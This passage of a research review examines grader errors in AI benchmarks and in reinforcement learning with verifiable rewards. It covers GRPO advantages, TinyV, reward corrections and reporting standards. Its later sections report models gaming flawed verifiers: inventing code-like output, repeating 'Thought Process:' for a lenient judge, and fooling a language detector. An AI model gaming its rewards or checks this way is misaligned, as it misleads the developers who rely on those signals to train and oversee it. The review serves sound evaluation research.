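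| Model that wrote the tests | Tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch | Incorrect patches caught | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6-sol caught the most incorrect patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. The second column shows the check that builders usually make, which gives little idea of how the tests treat other patches. The last column is a very strict standard, since a task has 133 patches on average and a single mistake fails it. Tests that didn't run properly get no credit for either kind of patch, so broken tests, rather than strict ones, account for some of the correct patches that weren't accepted.

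The labels can also be wrong. A patch counts as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests, so a valid patch that those tests wrongly rejected is labelled incorrect. Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or too closely tied to one solution, but some problems remain. One task involves a setting in the web server Caddy that lists several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's tests lost credit for ignoring the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. They also rejected a correct patch because it didn't report an error for an empty list. The issue specifies neither behaviour. Requiring the error was a fault in the generated tests, but ignoring the order may have been fairer than checking it.

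In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance across a wider range of agent tasks. They had 19 models write graders for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the graders accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. In one banking task, the grader rejected all nine valid solutions because it allowed only a fixed list of operations, which left out a harmless lookup that the rules permitted.

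In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from graders that rejected every solution they saw. Running a single correct solution would have exposed these graders, but some agents submitted theirs without ever seeing a solution pass. The remaining false rejections are harder to find because the grader accepts some correct work. Catching them requires a pool of test solutions that includes valid ones that differ from the reference. The pool itself can be tested with three worthless graders: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference. If any of them gets a perfect result, the pool is too small or too uniform.

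### Reporting both error rates

Benchmark builders should report both the share of wrong solutions each grader rejects (1 − g in the earlier formula) and the share of valid alternatives it accepts (1 − f). Accuracy alone can make a useless grader look good. For example, a grader that rejects everything is 90% accurate on a pool of 90 wrong solutions and 10 correct ones.

The second rate should leave out solutions that are essentially copies of the reference, since almost any grader accepts those. Ye and colleagues, for example, generated tests automatically from human-written patches, and the tests caught 274 of 381 wrong patches. The tests also rejected 6 correct patches, which the researchers report as 6 out of 257, a false rejection rate of 2.3%. But 160 of the 257 had the same code as the human patch and could hardly have failed, and another ten were the mislabelled ones. Among the remaining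 87, which were correct but differed from the human patch, the rate was 6.9%.

The six cases also show what such tests wrongly count as errors. One patch returned 15.104412573075518 where the test expected 15.104412573075516. The results differed because the human patch looked up a stored value and the other patch calculated it. Another patch reported an error for an invalid value that the human patch silently ignored, and reporting it was arguably an improvement.

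The second rate also depends on how varied the valid solutions are. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, judged a patch partly by whether previously passing tests still ran in a similar way after it was applied. According to Wu and colleagues, the method caught 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones in a pool of machine-generated patches. But it rejected 16 of 194 patches written by the software's developers, partly because valid fixes sometimes change how a program runs. Testing on the first pool alone would have shown no false rejections.

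For their audit, published in November 2026, Wu and colleagues compared 33 studies of patch correctness and drew up a minimum record for future ones. It covers:

- the exact task, including any requirements added later, and which tests the system could see while it worked
- how many candidate solutions the system produced and how it chose among them
- where the expected result of each test came from
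- which tests actually ran, including skipped tests and timeouts
- how reviewers reached their verdicts and where they disagreed
- the counts behind every percentage, and the cost of the checking

The protocol also includes a separate count of undecided cases. For a small pool, the result might read: "caught 36 of 40 wrong solutions, kept 19 of 25 valid alternatives, 5 undecided". Nobody has yet tested whether following the protocol leads to better decisions, as the paper acknowledges, but a careful evaluation team already has most of the information needed for the record.

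Reporting how much computing time each check takes helps other teams decide which ones they can run. Ye and colleagues used about 280 hours of computing time to generate tests and run them on 638 patches. Generating the tests took 246 of those hours, which later researchers can skip by reusing the tests on new patches.

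## When the grader supplies the reward in training

Developers also use graders to train models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts each problem several times, a verifier gives every attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the training program adjusts the model to make rewarded attempts more likely. A false rejection lowers a model's score on a benchmark, but in training it can teach the model to stop giving a correct answer.

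### A group of eight attempts

*Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares a group of attempts at the same problem. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes similar attempts more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct:

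| | Verifier accepts both | Verifier rejects one | Verifier rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Advantage, first correct attempt | +1.73 | +2.65 | 0 |
| Advantage, second correct attempt | +1.73 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Advantage, each wrong attempt | −0.58 | −0.38 | 0 |

A small constant in the formula prevents division by zero in the last column. In the middle column, training discourages the second correct answer exactly as much as each of the six wrong ones. If the verifier rejected that answer at random, later errors will fall on other answers and the effects will partly even out. If the verifier can't read that form of answer, training will discourage the form every time it appears.

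In the last column, the model learns nothing from a problem it solved twice. This affects hard problems most, because few attempts at them are correct. If the verifier independently rejects each correct attempt with 20% probability, it rejects every correct attempt in a group 20% of the time when there is one, 4% of the time when there are two, and almost never when there are six.

### TinyV

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured false rejections on a training set of over 250,000 mathematics problems. A small reasoning model wrote four responses to each problem, and a rule-based program called Prime Verifier graded them. The researchers kept the 226,000 responses that had a properly boxed answer but were marked wrong. Two language models then compared each answer with the reference, and both accepted 87,000 of them, or 38.5%. A manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake.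 The check didn't cover answers that either model had rejected, so the true share of false rejections may be higher.

The paper's abstract describes the figure as a share of "model-generated responses", which makes the problem sound much bigger than it is. The 226,000 were only the responses already marked wrong. The model wrote about a million in total, and 87,000 is about 9% of those. The false rejection rate, which is a share of correct responses, was probably 10% or a little more. (It would be 10% if all the other responses were correct, but some of them had no boxed answer.)

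Xu and colleagues next looked at training, using 5,000 hard questions with eight attempts at each. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked all eight attempts wrong on 50% of the questions, while the language models grading the same attempts did so on 35%. On the 15% of questions that make up the difference, the model being trained had solved the problem at least once but got no credit. The gap narrowed later in training.

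Their remedy, TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks only the answers Prime Verifier rejects. It adds about 6% to training time. The table gives accuracy after training, including for models trained on a separate set of questions with easily checked answers:

| Base model | Training | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
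| Qwen2.5-7B | Prime Verifier only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | easily checked questions | 53.0% | 72.6% | 38.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prime Verifier only | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | easily checked questions | 55.8% | 78.0% | 56.6% | 36.1% |

Averaged over all four benchmarks, TinyV adds 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for the other. Most of that gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions the researchers chose because their answers are hard to verify. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Prime Verifier graded those three, so it may have rejected some correct answers from the models trained with TinyV. But the training questions had already produced false rejections, which favours TinyV. The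 low HardVerify-Math scores in the "easily checked" rows suggest that leaving hard-to-check questions out of training also hurts performance.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. They also list modest gains from other improved verifiers. Using xVerify as the reward added 0.8 points, and a hybrid of rules and a model added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

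Xu and colleagues also offer a theorem that false rejections reduce "learnability", which they define as how far the model's distribution of answers moves in one training step. They assume that the success rate under correct rewards rises at every step but never doubles in one, and that it stays above the rate under false rejections. Their proof also needs the gap between the two rates to stay constant across steps, which they don't list as an assumption. This is questionable, because a model that learns more slowly should fall further behind. A larger movement also isn't necessarily an improvement, so the training results are better evidence than the theorem.

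### Random errors at known rates

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO with a grader that rejects a fraction f of correct answers and accepts a fraction g of wrong ones. The direction of learning depends on J = 1 − f − g, the same factor that shrinks the gaps between systems' scores on a benchmark. The model improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. Experiments on Python tasks, with errors added to the reward on purpose, fit this prediction. In the paper's theory, errors affect only the speed of learning when J is positive, so a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the steps needed to reach the same accuracy.

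Several experiments have found this kind of tolerance. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Gupta and Joshi report that its model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model scored within about one point of clean training when rewards were reversed for up to 20% of groups of attempts. But reversing just 10% of individual rewards lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. A likely reason is that reversing the rewards for a whole group of eight wrong attempts leaves them all equal, so the model isn't updated, while reversing only one gives that wrong answer an advantage of 2.65.

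Extra training doesn't always make up for the loss. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added both kinds of error to training on school mathematics problems and found that the accuracy gap persisted even with much more computing power. However, the extra computing power went into more attempts per problem, while the theory is about more training steps. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

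The choice of model also makes some of these results hard to interpret. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. One of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on a standard benchmark when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why, but one explanation is that the benchmark was already in the model's training data. If noisy rewards lower such a model's score only slightly, that may be weak evidence that the method tolerates errors.

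### Correcting the reward

If f and g are known, researchers can correct each reward with the earlier formula for benchmark scores, subtracting g and dividing by 1 − f − g. With f at 0.2 and g at zero, an accepted attempt gets 1.25 and a rejected one gets 0, so a correct attempt receives 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 on average, as it should. But GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so 1.25 and 0 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. Researchers using GRPO therefore have to apply the correction after standardising.

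Cai, Wang and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this a *backward* correction, which needs both error rates. Their *forward* correction needs only the false rejection rate, which they estimate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small language model. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 with a verifier made to reject certain answer formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. The correction in *Noise-corrected GRPO* gained up to 6.7 points with reward models whose error rates were estimated from labelled examples.

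These corrections don't identify which rejected attempts were correct. In the group of eight, the second correct attempt would still get the same treatment as the six wrong ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes one such correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. TinyV takes more compute to run, but it can restore the second correct attempt's reward.

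The corrections also assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful for attempts at the same problem. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors within groups of eight. Clustering was weak for answers with units but strong for intervals and symbolic expressions. Xin acknowledges that some of it may reflect the difficulty of the problem. However, if two correct attempts write the answer in the same form, the verifier accepts both or rejects both, so a 20% false rejection rate means that both are rejected 20% of the time, instead of the 4% expected if errors were independent.

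Wrong references are even harder to correct for, because the grader then rejects the right answer and rewards a particular wrong one. An earlier study had reported that training on only wrong answers came within 5% of training on correct ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) rechecked that study's data and found that 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were right, either because the original reference listed only one of several valid answers or because the verifier had missed an equivalent form. These false rejections had made bad training data look almost harmless. After Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers, training on the rest lowered scores by 8.5 to 10 points. With half the answers wrong, none of the corrections they tried did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO.

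The wrong answers in that experiment came from the same model before training, so it could easily produce them again. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026), a study of speech recognition, explains that if no attempt in a group reproduces the reference's mistake, every attempt loses the same credit and the comparison within the group cancels the loss. A model that makes the mistake 1% of the time will include it in about 8% of groups of eight, compared with 94% for a model that makes it 30% of the time.

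### Which error does more harm

False acceptance seems to be more dangerous than false rejection, though not in every case. With clean rewards, the coding model trained by Rad and colleagues scored 20.8. At the same J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. This gap is small, and it comes from random errors. It can be much larger when a model can learn what triggers the error.

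Egashira and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems, where they could always check the true answer. When the verifier rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark, the model stopped using the mark and became about as accurate as with clean rewards. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. False rejections stop affecting the model once it avoids what triggers them, whereas finding a trigger for false acceptances leads the model to use it more often.

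This also happens with verifiers that nobody has deliberately broken. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a language-model judge that readily gave high scores for the opening words of an argument. In the end, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

But a false acceptance that the model can't learn to trigger may do little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on the same coding tasks with either the original weak tests or stricter ones. According to the review, the weak tests raised the training reward by about eight points but made almost no difference to accuracy on new tasks. (Only about half of the programs that passed the weak tests and failed the strict ones were actually wrong, so the strict tests had a false rejection problem of their own.)

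Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer observes during training, including the reward, is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. They add separate audits of correctness and use the results to adjust training.

### Learning the reference's form or method

A model trained with a narrow verifier might learn to imitate the reference. There is direct evidence that models adapt the *form* of their answers to what the verifier accepts. In the most extreme test by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

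GRPO can change how a model writes its answers even when the model has nothing left to learn about the problem. If all eight attempts are correct, a perfect verifier gives no training signal. If the verifier rejects four because of their notation, the accepted four get an advantage of +1 and the rejected four get −1, so the model learns only which notation to use.

Models may also give up valid *methods*. This is still a conjecture, but the theory of Rad and colleagues makes it plausible. They find that GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever correct approach was most common at the start, even with a perfect verifier. A verifier that rejects one approach could therefore determine which one survives. Losing a method would probably matter more than losing a notation, because some problems may be solvable only by that method.

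Gupta and Joshi describe no direct test of this among the 58 studies. Researchers could test it by training a model on theorems that can be proved in two ways, with a verifier that accepts only one of the two methods. They could then grade the model's new proofs with a verifier that accepts both, and count how often the model still uses the rejected method and how many theorems it can no longer prove.
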